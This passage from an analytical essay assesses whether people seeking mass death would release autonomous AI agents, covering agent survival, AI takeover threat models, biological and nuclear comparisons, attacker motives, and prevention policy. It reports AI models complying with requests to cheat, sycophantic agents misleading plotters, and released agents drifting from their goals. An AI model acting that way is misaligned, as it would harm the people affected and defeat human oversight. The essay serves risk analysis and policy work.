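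It also makes responsibility harder to assign. Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicidal futures into five ordered categories. In the first, nobody intends to kill. In the other four, the intention belongs to a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself, in that order. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest. The category for individuals covers a fairly small group of people with AI assistants.

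Deliberate release by an omnicidal actor belongs there, even if the agent does all the planning and killing, because human individuals come before AI in the order. It would stay there if the agent's methods or targets changed, since Critch and Tsimerman require only that a human originally intended to kill. A large sect like Aum might count as an institution. If someone gave an agent a murderous goal as a joke and it succeeded, the case would fall elsewhere, because no human would have intended any deaths. The intention, if an agent can have one, would be the AI's.

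That sorting is reasonable as a record of who started the catastrophe, but it is less useful for judging whether one could happen, because the agent would have to do the same things whether its release was sincere or a joke.

### Surviving the response

The agent's opponents would have better models. By Raschka's figures, the best open model was about three months behind in general ability, and by Epoch's, the gap in hacking was about twice that. A released agent would also fall further behind over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. An agent could keep up by moving to each new open model, but it would have to pass its goal to a successor that might refuse it or understand it differently.

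Companies also reserve some of their strongest tools for defence. Lee reports that in August OpenAI gave approved security professionals a version of GPT-5.6 for finding software flaws, and that it found previously unknown ones in the engine behind Google Chrome, which Google then fixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

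However, a better model does not help an organisation that can't use it quickly. In September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. A hospital has to test a change before letting software make it, whereas an attacker loses little if an attempt breaks something. Even when a stronger model helps defenders fix a flaw, the published fix can help attackers exploit it. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

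On balance, the defenders' lead should matter more as time passes. An agent might have the advantage for the first few days, when nobody knows it exists. After that, companies and governments could study it, warn the owners of infected machines, and cut off its accounts and servers. If it runs on an open-weight model, they could also download the same model and learn how it tends to behave. An agent with copies in many countries might survive for a long time, as some computer worms have, but most likely in a reduced form and without the data centres it would need to do anything difficult.

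Even an agent that nobody managed to shut down would need people to keep its computers running. The computers need electricity, and power stations need fuel, operators and spare parts. A data centre cut off from the grid has generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. Chips and cooling systems fail, and somebody has to replace them. New chips come from some of the most complicated factories in the world, which rely on suppliers in dozens of countries.

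The more people an agent with an omnicidal goal killed, the fewer would be left to keep it running. Attacks on power grids, an obvious way to cause widespread harm, would also shut down its own hardware. RAND's team thought the agent would need to keep acting even after society had started to collapse, in order to reach the survivors. It would have to do this while its computers were failing. To avoid this problem, it would first need robots that could run mines, factories and power stations without human help, and it would have to build or capture them while people could still resist.

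An omnicidal actor would need the agent to keep running until everyone was dead, but would not care whether it survived after that. Lasting that long seems far beyond any agent available in late 2026. It would probably remain so even if agents became much better at hacking, because the capabilities they lack are physical. This obstacle would weaken if robots came to run more of the economy for ordinary commercial reasons, since an agent could then take over machines that others had built.

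### Harm short of extinction

Most of these obstacles make human extinction harder but do little to protect any particular city. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be one of the worst acts of terrorism in history, yet more than 99.999 per cent of humanity would survive. For such an attack, the agent would need control of one dangerous system, or one willing and competent helper, for perhaps a few days, so shutting it down a week later would be too late to save the victims. It would not have to reach isolated communities, run without human support or keep to its goal for years.

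The same reasoning applies to releases by people who do not want extinction. A misanthropic actor might be satisfied with a long failure of power and water in winter, which would kill people through cold, untreated illness and accidents. An agent might cause many of these deaths without understanding much about the systems it had broken. The death toll would depend heavily on luck and on how quickly engineers could restore supplies, so the actor could not count on a particular number.

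The evidence for this lesser danger is also incomplete. Agents have taken over simulated company networks, and one has taken over a simulated industrial system in fewer than half of its attempts. Criminals have used agents to steal records from governments. To kill thousands of people, an agent would also have to contend with defenders who react, working safety equipment and repair crews, and no published test includes all three. An agent running on an open-weight model in December 2026 would probably fail to kill many people. That could change by the middle of 2027, when open models may match the hacking ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November. An agent's dependence on power stations and chip factories will take much longer to change.

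## Would an autonomous agent suit such people better than other weapons?

For most people who want mass death, a released AI agent would be a worse choice than a gun, a bomb or an agent they controlled. They couldn't aim the released agent or call it back, and in late 2026 it would probably kill few people. The lack of control matters less to someone who wants everybody dead, and hardly at all to someone who wants AI to replace humanity.

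### Familiar and unfamiliar weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. It explains that terrorist groups tend to be conservative about technology because a new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and every test gives the police another chance to notice. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), an American defence news site, argues that terrorists are most likely to use AI to make their gun and bomb attacks more effective, since these already kill thousands of people a year.

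The table compares familiar weapons with less familiar ones. The entries are rough judgements, especially in the last four rows, because no terrorist has yet caused mass death by those means.

| Weapon | People needed | Skill and materials | Spreads unaided? | Control | Reliability | Chance of discovery beforehand | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and explosives | One | Little for guns, more for bombs | No | High | High for guns, lower for homemade bombs | Moderate | Usually dozens of deaths at most |
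| Chemical weapons | Usually several | A trained chemist and a laboratory | No | Moderate | Low to moderate | High | Dozens to thousands |
| Engineered pathogen | One expert or a small team | Rare laboratory skill | Yes, if contagious | Almost none after release | Very low so far | Moderate to high | Possibly millions or more |
| Provoking nuclear war | One well-placed insider or a group | Exceptional access or political skill | Yes, if states retaliate | None once it starts | Very low | High | Hundreds of millions or more |
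| AI agent under direction | One | Some computer skill, money for computers | Only if its user allows it | High while its user is free | Good for many computer tasks, untested for mass killing | Moderate | Depends on the agent and on physical help |
| Released AI agent | One | Much the same | Perhaps, where it can find computers | None | Low over long periods | Low before release, high afterwards | Few deaths today, possibly many later |

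A released agent most resembles a contagious pathogen, because both might spread without further help and neither can be called back. But a pathogen copies itself inside people, who are everywhere, whereas a capable agent needs data-centre chips, whose owners can switch them off. An agent might also drift from the goal it was given. A pathogen has no goal, although it may mutate into something milder.

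Starting a nuclear war would require even more luck. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could not plausibly obtain enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to get states to fire theirs. They might interfere with weapon control systems or deceive leaders into thinking a rival had attacked. Either way, success would depend on how a few officials reacted, and deception would probably work only during an already tense crisis.

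### Why biological attacks are rare

Whether such people would prefer to release an agent depends partly on why attackers have avoided other weapons that spread by themselves. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001. She says such attacks are rare mainly because biological weapons are hard to make and are bad weapons.

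Viruses are bad weapons because attackers can't control when they spread or whom they infect. Attackers who wanted to protect their own side would have to vaccinate it first, which is hard to hide. RISE's typhoid injections had the same drawback. Olvera writes that, for almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

Specialists disagree widely about how hard such weapons are to make. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans had the skill and resources to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought that counting private companies might raise the figure by up to three times. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70 people in universities. The estimates differ mainly because the two disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and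 whether colleagues would notice.

Even on the higher estimate, almost none of the people who could carry out such an attack have tried. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the number of attacks has not risen with the number of graduates. This is good evidence that people with the skill rarely want to use it this way, but weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone had the skill.

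AI could spread the skill, but it also helps people plan bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, as Olvera points out. If every option becomes easier, an attacker who already preferred bombs has no new reason to switch. AI has also helped less with laboratory work than with planning. Transformer describes a study by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some with a language model from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference.

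Current models are much better than those of mid-2025, so the same study might well have a different result today. But part of the difficulty is manual skill, which written instructions don't provide. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera stresses that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor at the bench.

### People who don't need to aim

Most of the drawbacks of biological weapons matter only to an attacker who wants somebody to survive. CSIS notes that even the Islamic State would not want to harm large numbers of its own supporters. An omnicidal actor has nobody to protect, so a weapon that nobody can aim or recall loses its main disadvantage. CSIS therefore sees a greater danger in nihilistic individuals and cults than in ordinary terrorist groups.

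The same reasoning applies to a released agent, and it is the main argument for thinking some people would choose one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states that one person could cause a loss of control by unleashing "a capable, unsafeguarded AI agent". It suggests that such an agent might copy North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and use the money to run copies of itself in scattered data centres. It is plausible that one person would be enough, but nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining a capable agent, since the same paper calls ChaosGPT and similar demonstrations impotent.

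Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics use this reasoning to argue that the history of terrorism is a poor guide to whether a small group will ever kill millions. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, and the anthrax letters killed five. But a person who thinks the world would be better without humans, because of what people do to nature or because life contains too much suffering, would get no closer to that goal by killing a few hundred people, and would add to the world's misery. Such a person would therefore do nothing while nobody could kill everyone, but might act once somebody could.

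Some people who want to kill everyone may be waiting for a weapon that could do it, which is a good reason not to be reassured by the small number of past attacks. We would expect to have heard nothing from them whether or not they exist, so we can't use this argument to estimate how many there are. The known cases do not fit it well, since Eric Harris and Guy Bartkus did not wait for such a weapon.

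Someone patient enough to wait for a method that could kill everyone would presumably check whether it was likely to work. They would not mind that an agent can't be aimed, but they would care a great deal about its reliability, because a failed release might cause the pointless suffering they wanted to avoid and would put governments on guard against the next attempt. An agent released in late 2026 would fail that check. The people least put off by its unreliability are those who act on impulse or care little about the result.

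### Motivation, capability and contingency

Kallenborn and Ackerman offer a more systematic way to compare these choices. They assess three routes by how strongly an actor must want to cause existential harm (motivation), what resources and knowledge the actor needs (capability), and how far success depends on circumstances the actor doesn't control (contingency).

- In an *existential attack*, terrorists try to destroy humanity or civilisation, either directly or by provoking others to do it. This takes extraordinary capability.
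- An *existential spoiler* is an attack on something that protects humanity, such as a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid. The capability needed may be modest, but the sabotage does no existential harm unless a disaster is already on its way.
- *Systemic harm* is a side effect of more ordinary terrorism. A frightened government might, for example, remove the safeguards from a powerful AI in order to hunt down a terrorist group. No one involved needs to want extinction, but a long chain of events has to go wrong.

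They add that capability and contingency probably trade off, because an attacker with few means must rely more on luck. Releasing an agent would be an existential attack if the person intended one, though the agent would supply most of the necessary capability. The person might need no more skill than a saboteur. But success would depend on many things outside their control, including whether the agent kept to its goal, whether it found computers to run on and how quickly defenders reacted. The motivation required could also be low, since somebody might start the agent as a stunt.

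Kallenborn and Ackerman considered superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, but not today's agents. Terrorists who controlled or inspired a superintelligence might use it to take over society, strip the Earth of resources or exterminate humanity. Even a superintelligence told only to make paperclips, or to find the last digit of pi, might try to acquire unlimited resources and treat people as a threat or as raw material. They argue that safety standards would help little because terrorists could ignore them.

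They describe a danger that is zero until somebody builds such a machine, then rises at once and keeps rising as knowledge of how to reproduce the machine spreads. Governments and companies would meanwhile try to reduce the danger.

Open-weight models could spread access much faster, because anyone can download one and rent the handful of chips needed to run it. If companies keep publishing such models, terrorists could wait for one that was capable enough instead of building a superintelligence or infiltrating a company that had one.

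Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, asked Ackerman about a malevolent AI that terrorists had instructed to destroy humanity. Ackerman called the idea highly speculative and said that the necessary kind of AI might be five years away, fifty years away or impossible. He considered spoilers much more plausible and said he would not lose sleep over existential terrorism. Agents have improved greatly in the three years since, particularly at hacking, so his doubts about the AI need more qualification now, but the physical obstacles to killing everyone have changed much less.

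### Directing an agent or letting it go

Even someone who didn't care who died might prefer to direct a capable agent rather than release it. They could then correct its mistakes, try again after a failure and do physical jobs that it couldn't. Critch and Tsimerman implicitly assume this in their scenario of omnicide by individuals. In that scenario, several groups use realistic simulations of the world to train themselves and their AI systems, rehearse a coordinated attack until they have removed its weak points, and stay involved until the end.

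For the attacker, a serious drawback of human direction is that the plan depends on one person and stops if they are arrested, die or change their mind. A released agent could carry on without them, but nobody would be there to correct it if it drifted from its goal. The better choice for a long campaign therefore depends on whether the person or the agent is likely to fail first.

For instance, someone with a 5 per cent chance of arrest each month has a 54 per cent chance of still being free after a year (0.95<sup>12</sup>). If a released agent has a 99 per cent chance each day of keeping its goal, it has only a 2.6 per cent chance of keeping it for the year, so directing the agent is much better than releasing it. At 99.9 per cent a day, the agent's chance rises to 69 per cent and releasing it becomes the better option. Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison suggests that release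 will become more attractive as agents become more dependable.

Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway when it learned that a police raid was coming. A person who had been directing an agent might likewise release it if they learned of a coming raid, even if they had never planned to.

### Apocalyptic groups

An apocalyptic group usually wants some people to survive and wants to take part in the events. Aum had appointed ministers for the world after the war, and Shoko Asahara changed the date of the catastrophe as he pleased. A released agent would not take orders from a prophet, and it would spare the chosen only if somebody had told it to and it obeyed.

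A group that cared what the agent did might still overlook this if it mistakenly believed that the agent was on its side. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention that someone who wanted to rule the world might release a superintelligence, believing that it shared their ideology. A sect that regarded an AI as a messenger or a god might see giving up control as obedience rather than a risk.

Releasing an autonomous agent would also suit believers who expect no physical survivors, although Heaven's Gate shows that such beliefs don't always lead to violence against outsiders. Release would be a poor fit for most apocalyptic groups, and the exceptions depend on unusual beliefs about AI or death.

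### Ecological extremists

An ecological extremist wants a living planet with few or no people. But an agent able to kill everyone would need power stations, mines and factories to keep itself running, and would have no reason to stop building them once the people had gone. Critch and Tsimerman describe a future in which machines cover farmland with solar panels and ignore pollution poisonous only to living things. In another of their scenarios, AI systems win a war against humanity and then harvest the whole biosphere for fuel and building materials. These are stories rather than forecasts, but they would give anyone who loved wild nature reason to worry.

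Many such people also hate technology itself. *Beyond Misuse* draws on Mauro Lubrano's research into anti-technology extremists, whose grievances include lost jobs, growing inequality, alienation and the erosion of human identity. AI is an obvious target for them. In 2011 the Mexican bombers who first used the name ITS published a manifesto warning that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into a "grey goo" ruled by intelligent machines. Releasing a self-copying AI would help bring about what they said they were fighting.

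An autonomous agent is a better fit for someone who wants only industrial society to collapse. An agent that damaged power and communications would also cut off its own computers, so it would be less likely to survive and consume the biosphere. A follower of Ted Kaczynski might accept that and use the agent to destroy other technology. But the same person could direct the agent instead of letting it act autonomously, and choose targets that pose less risk to wildlife.

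### People who want to end suffering

Knutsson's warning that an AI might fill space with beings that can suffer applies to a released agent too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes how this could happen. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a powerful AI would have a reason to spread. It might then build worker robots, or run detailed simulations of past life on Earth for research, and some of these might be able to suffer. An AI without compassion would create them for even a slight benefit. Evolution provides a weak precedent. It also lacks compassion, and it has produced immense pain in wild animals.

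The possible harm is so large that a small chance of it can outweigh a larger chance of success. Suppose humanity, left alone, would cause 100 units of future suffering, and releasing an agent has a 90 per cent chance of changing nothing, a 9 per cent chance of ending all suffering and a 1 per cent chance of leading to 10,000 units. The expected suffering after release is 0.9 × 100 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 190 units. This is nearly twice the suffering expected from doing nothing, although release is nine times as likely to end suffering as to increase it.

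Humans might also spread suffering through space, using AI that they fully control. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. If controlled AI would create more, the conclusion could be reversed. But somebody who doesn't know whether an irreversible act would make things better or worse has a poor reason to do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends reducing the chance of the worst AI outcomes and cooperating with people who want humanity to survive.

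Not everyone reasons this carefully. Bartkus ignored his own preference for peaceful deaths, and an efilist might wrongly believe that an agent would work like the imaginary red button. The philosophy does little to restrain people who use it mainly to justify violence they already wanted.

### Grievance killers

A person who kills out of hatred or humiliation usually wants to be present, choose the victims and be seen. The average American mass shooter is a man in his thirties who acts alone and has no special expertise, and Transformer asks whether he would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he could. The same question applies to an AI agent. If he released one, the harm would come later, to people he would never see, and there might be no public sign that he was responsible.

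Killing everyone would also leave him without an audience. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would receive a terrorist's message if no one survived, and suggest it might be intended for God, nature or some future species. Such an audience could satisfy a religious killer, but not someone who wants former classmates to be sorry.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine people who would see killing everybody as the ultimate expression of their own dominance. Such people might like the idea of releasing an autonomous agent, but doing so would hand that power to the agent. They would probably enjoy threatening a release more than carrying it out. An agent would better suit a suicidal attacker who likes the thought of harm continuing after their death, or a member of an online network who wants credit for starting something outrageous, and neither would need to want extinction.

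### People who want AI to take over

A wish for AI to replace humanity is the motive that best fits releasing an autonomous agent. Critch and Tsimerman include people who would like a "fresh start" in which AI inherits the world without humanity's flaws. A pathogen or a nuclear war would do little to achieve this, because it would destroy the industry that AI depends on. An agent under human direction would also be unsuitable, because giving up control is part of the goal.

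Many people with this wish would not be omnicidal actors. Some might hope that humans would live on comfortably, or die out gradually without anyone killing them. They might release an agent with instructions that tell it to survive and grow but don't mention harming anyone. Searches for violent extremists would tend to miss them, as well as people who want to free an AI system from its restrictions, whom Bengio and colleagues describe.

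Apart from these people, releasing an agent best suits an individual who wants human extinction, wants no audience, has some computer skill, and expects to be caught or die before succeeding alone. No known attacker matches that description. Harris and Bartkus had the closest aims, but Bartkus recorded a manifesto and Harris may also have expected an audience.

### Agents in place of accomplices

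Human accomplices are a common weakness in a plot because they may refuse to help or go to the police. An agent could matter most by replacing them, whether or not it is released. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses the term "hench-agents" for AI that bad actors employ to speed up, expand or hide their crimes.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that machines are more obedient helpers than people. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for somebody else to report the results of die rolls, knowing that higher numbers would earn them more money. The instructions went to 975 human agents and to GPT-4. When an instruction called for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although complying would have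 earned them more. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, as did three other language models tested later. Strongly worded prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Cheating for a few cents is different from mass murder, and newer models may behave differently. Still, far more than half of people would refuse to help with a massacre, so an agent that complied would make a bigger difference there. A determined person could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and use that. The half who refused in the experiment only declined to cheat, whereas a person asked to help kill thousands might also report the request.

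The researchers also found that the way people give instructions affects what they ask for. About 95 per cent of participants reported their own die rolls honestly, but when they could set a machine's goal on a dial that ran from accuracy to profit, only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A vague goal let them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Some people who could never bring themselves to plan a killing might therefore set an agent a goal that implied one. However, when participants wrote their instructions in ordinary words, as users of AI agents do, only about a quarter asked for cheating, and they were no more likely to ask it of a machine than of a person.

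Replacing accomplices with agents would make a plot much easier to hide. If each recruit has an independent 10 per cent chance of informing, a plot with fourteen recruits has a 23 per cent chance of staying secret. If agents could do the work of ten of them, the chance would rise to 66 per cent (0.9<sup>4</sup>). The true gain would probably be smaller, because the four remaining recruits would be the ones who handled materials or worked in a laboratory. They would know more about the plot than most and have more reason to be frightened.

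Accomplices also contribute things that an agent can't easily supply. Daniel Park allegedly provided Bartkus with chemicals and worked beside him in a garage. Members of a group can teach one another by demonstration and keep up each other's resolve. CSIS argues that AI may improve a group's planning but doesn't replace the trust, experience and coordination that advanced attacks require. That is convincing for an attack in a city, where people have to turn up and perform under stress, but less so for an attack carried out entirely on computers.

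In principle, an agent could also give the frank criticism that Aum's leader never received, because it would have no career to protect and no fear of punishment. But Transformer reports that in company tests of two leading models from around the start of 2026, the models helped experts but confused novices. This was partly due to poor strategic judgement and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic agent might tell an incompetent plotter that a useless weapon was ready, as frightened followers might have done.

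An agent that runs on a company's service leaves records that staff may read and pass to the police. One that runs on the plotter's own machines won't report the plot unless its training has inclined it to, but it may misunderstand the plan or depart from it. The plotter can watch for such failures while directing the agent, but not after releasing it. Agents are therefore most useful to plotters who keep control of them, especially when every step of the work happens on a computer. Such a plot might need no recruits, in which case the police would have to discover it without an informer like the two who exposed RISE.

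## What could prevent a release, and what would prevention cost?

The police might prevent a release by finding the person planning it, but a search for people who want humanity dead would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. AI companies might also prevent one by denying that person access to capable agents, though most controls on an AI model stop working once a company has published its weights.

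### Finding the person

Torres argued in 2016 that studying the people who might use a weapon, as well as the weapon itself, reveals more ways to reduce the danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman propose that each state assign someone in its intelligence or police services to identify terrorists who want to destroy humanity. This would not have to mean a new agency. Because the threat is so rare, the same people could advise on apocalyptic cults generally, or work on mass-casualty terrorism and meet only when a case arises. They would share what they learned with other countries, even hostile ones, because such terrorists threaten everyone.

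Kallenborn and Ackerman propose that these officers watch at least three kinds of organisation: terrorist groups that openly want to end humanity, factions with that aim inside groups that mostly don't share it, and non-terrorist groups with active apocalyptic beliefs. Such monitoring would have suited Aum Shinrikyo, which published its prophecies, but it suits AI agents less well because the person most likely to release one has no organisation to watch.

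They also suggest looking for extreme misanthropy among staff who could sabotage projects that protect humanity, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. AI companies could screen employees who can copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. These checks would affect relatively few people, who would all know about them before taking the job.

Threat assessment deals with individuals. The US Secret Service helped develop it in the 1990s by studying people who had attacked or tried to attack public figures. It usually begins when somebody reports a worrying remark or act. A team that may include police officers, psychologists and teachers then looks for signs that the person is moving towards violence, such as choosing a target or acquiring a weapon. The team can involve the courts, but it can also arrange treatment, help with any crisis the person is facing, and stay in touch.

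Most lone attackers tell somebody what they intend, so such a team often has a warning to investigate. It would have less evidence if the plan were to release an agent. A bomber has to obtain materials and usually test them, as Guy Bartkus apparently did in YouTube videos. Somebody preparing a release might only rent computers and type instructions, as programmers do every day. The team would depend almost entirely on what the person had said, and someone planning a stunt might have said nothing alarming.

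### False alarms

Instead of waiting for reports, a government could use software to screen everyone's messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 dangerous people and 100 million others, and that the software flags 99 per cent of the dangerous people and 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 99 dangerous people and raise about one million false alarms, so only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be dangerous.

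If officers spent two hours on each case, they would need two million hours, or about 1,200 people working full time for a year. If each check's mistakes were unrelated to the others', a second check with the same accuracy would leave 98 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones, and a third would leave 97 and 100. But real mistakes would overlap, since a novelist who writes about the end of the world might fail every check that examined what people write. Later checks would have to examine what people do, and a person preparing to release an agent may do very little that looks unusual.

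An accuracy of 99 per cent is also unrealistic. Measuring a screen's accuracy would require testing it on many known cases, and only two known attackers, Bartkus and Eric Harris, sought extinction itself.

Threat assessment reduces false alarms by starting with a much smaller group. Suppose friends and relatives report 1,000 people, of whom ten are dangerous. A check with the same 99 per cent accuracy would flag about ten dangerous people and ten harmless ones. But it would miss the other 90 dangerous people in the country, whom nobody reported.

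### Suspicion of beliefs

Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge that monitoring peaceful apocalyptic groups could violate freedom of religion and speech. It could also mislead those doing the monitoring. In *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020), Justin Meggitt criticises scholars who use "apocalyptic" as a synonym for "religious", assume that apocalyptic beliefs always matter most to the people who hold them, and treat very different groups as alike. In one American survey, nearly three in ten participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Even a tenth of that share would be about seven million American adults, almost all of them harmless.

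Secular pessimists who oppose killing, as most antinatalists seem to, face the same danger. Treating them as suspects would be unfair and could make everyone less safe. Two recruits exposed RISE, and the efilist Amanda Sukenick has reportedly talked people out of violence. Members of these communities may hear about a plot long before the police do, but they will have a strong reason to keep quiet if belonging to a forum can get them investigated. The police would probably learn more by investigating threats and preparations, whatever the person's philosophy, and by making it easy for moderators to contact them.

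AI agents could also increase the number of people with violent intentions. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns of "agentic proselytisers" that would look for people vulnerable to extremism, approach them under invented identities and hold personal conversations with many of them at once. It proposes measures for AI providers and online platforms as well as security agencies, since the companies might notice a recruitment campaign first.

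### What companies and laws require

A company that runs a model on its own computers can examine customers' requests. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may tell the police if they judge the threat serious and imminent. Closing an account is a weaker response, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. Reporting more users might catch more plots, but it would also produce more false alarms on a service with hundreds of millions of users. It would also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they don't intend to act on.

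California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

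The Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to describing a released agent. It includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder if a human did it. The definition applies if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the law does not require companies to monitor every account or forbid them to publish model weights.

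Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk.

These laws therefore cover open-weight models on paper, but they impose duties on the developer rather than on everyone who downloads the model. After an incident, the developer can't repair or recall the downloaded copies. Even SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. A foreign developer may also be hard to punish, and a small one may fall below the laws' thresholds.

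### Publishing weights and tracing agents

The decision to publish a model's weights therefore matters more than most rules that apply afterwards. A developer can keep the weights private, delay publication until defenders have had time to fix known flaws, or remove dangerous knowledge before release, as Moonshot partly did. Each choice has drawbacks. Researchers lose a model they could have studied, users who can't send private data to a company lose a tool, and the companies that keep their weights gain power over everyone else.

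One developer's restraint may also achieve little if others publish similar models. If five developers can build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). Voluntary caution would work much better if all the developers followed the same rule, but that would require cooperation between rival companies and between the United States and China.

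After a release, the best place to stop a capable agent is probably the data centre where it runs. Companies that rent out large numbers of chips could verify customers' identities, keep records of payments and answer urgent requests from the police or from one another. An agent might get round an identity check with stolen documents, and a mistaken shutdown could interrupt a legitimate business. Customers with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents, would lose some of it. But these checks would affect far fewer people than a search for dangerous beliefs, and they would work the same way against a sincere release, a stunt or an accidental escape.

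Penalties could also help, mainly by deterring stunts, because someone who wants to amuse an audience has more reason to fear prison than someone who is willing to die. Developers could include spending limits and a working stop button in agent programs by default. Someone who starts an agent as a joke might not bother to remove them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All of these measures leave gaps. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would happen if a new technology made such gaps fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

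In Bostrom's main example, an alternative history, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could keep this secret for long or confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom thinks that hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity would lead enough people to use the method that many cities would be destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered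 greatly for it. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom doubts that changing people's minds would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to attack, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. His estimate treats the number required as equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, and so on. If 1,000 people were willing to attack, reducing them to 500 would help only if the technology required between 501 and 1,000 attackers. That accounts for about a tenth of the cases in which 1,000 attackers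 would be enough, so the risk would fall by about 10 per cent. If a million people were willing, halving their number would reduce the risk by about 5 per cent.

This reasoning assumes a technology so easy to use that nearly everyone who wanted to use it would succeed. In late 2026, attempts to cause mass death with an agent would be rare and would usually fail, so halving the number of people who try would roughly halve the danger. Efforts to help or stop dangerous individuals are therefore more useful now than they would be in the world Bostrom describes.

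### Watching everybody

Bostrom argues that if a black ball appeared, states would need to intercept anybody who started to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. At $140 per person a year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, which he puts at under 1 per cent of world output.

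Bostrom also suggests that, after explosions had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The hypothetical message-screening software would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. To reach Bostrom's ratio, it could wrongly flag at most one harmless person in 10,000.

Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason to build this system, to be weighed against others, and does not conclude that anyone should build it. He also lists several dangers. Despots could use the system to crush rebellions, and majorities could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. Building it in advance and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before it could operate, but does not claim that this would work in practice.

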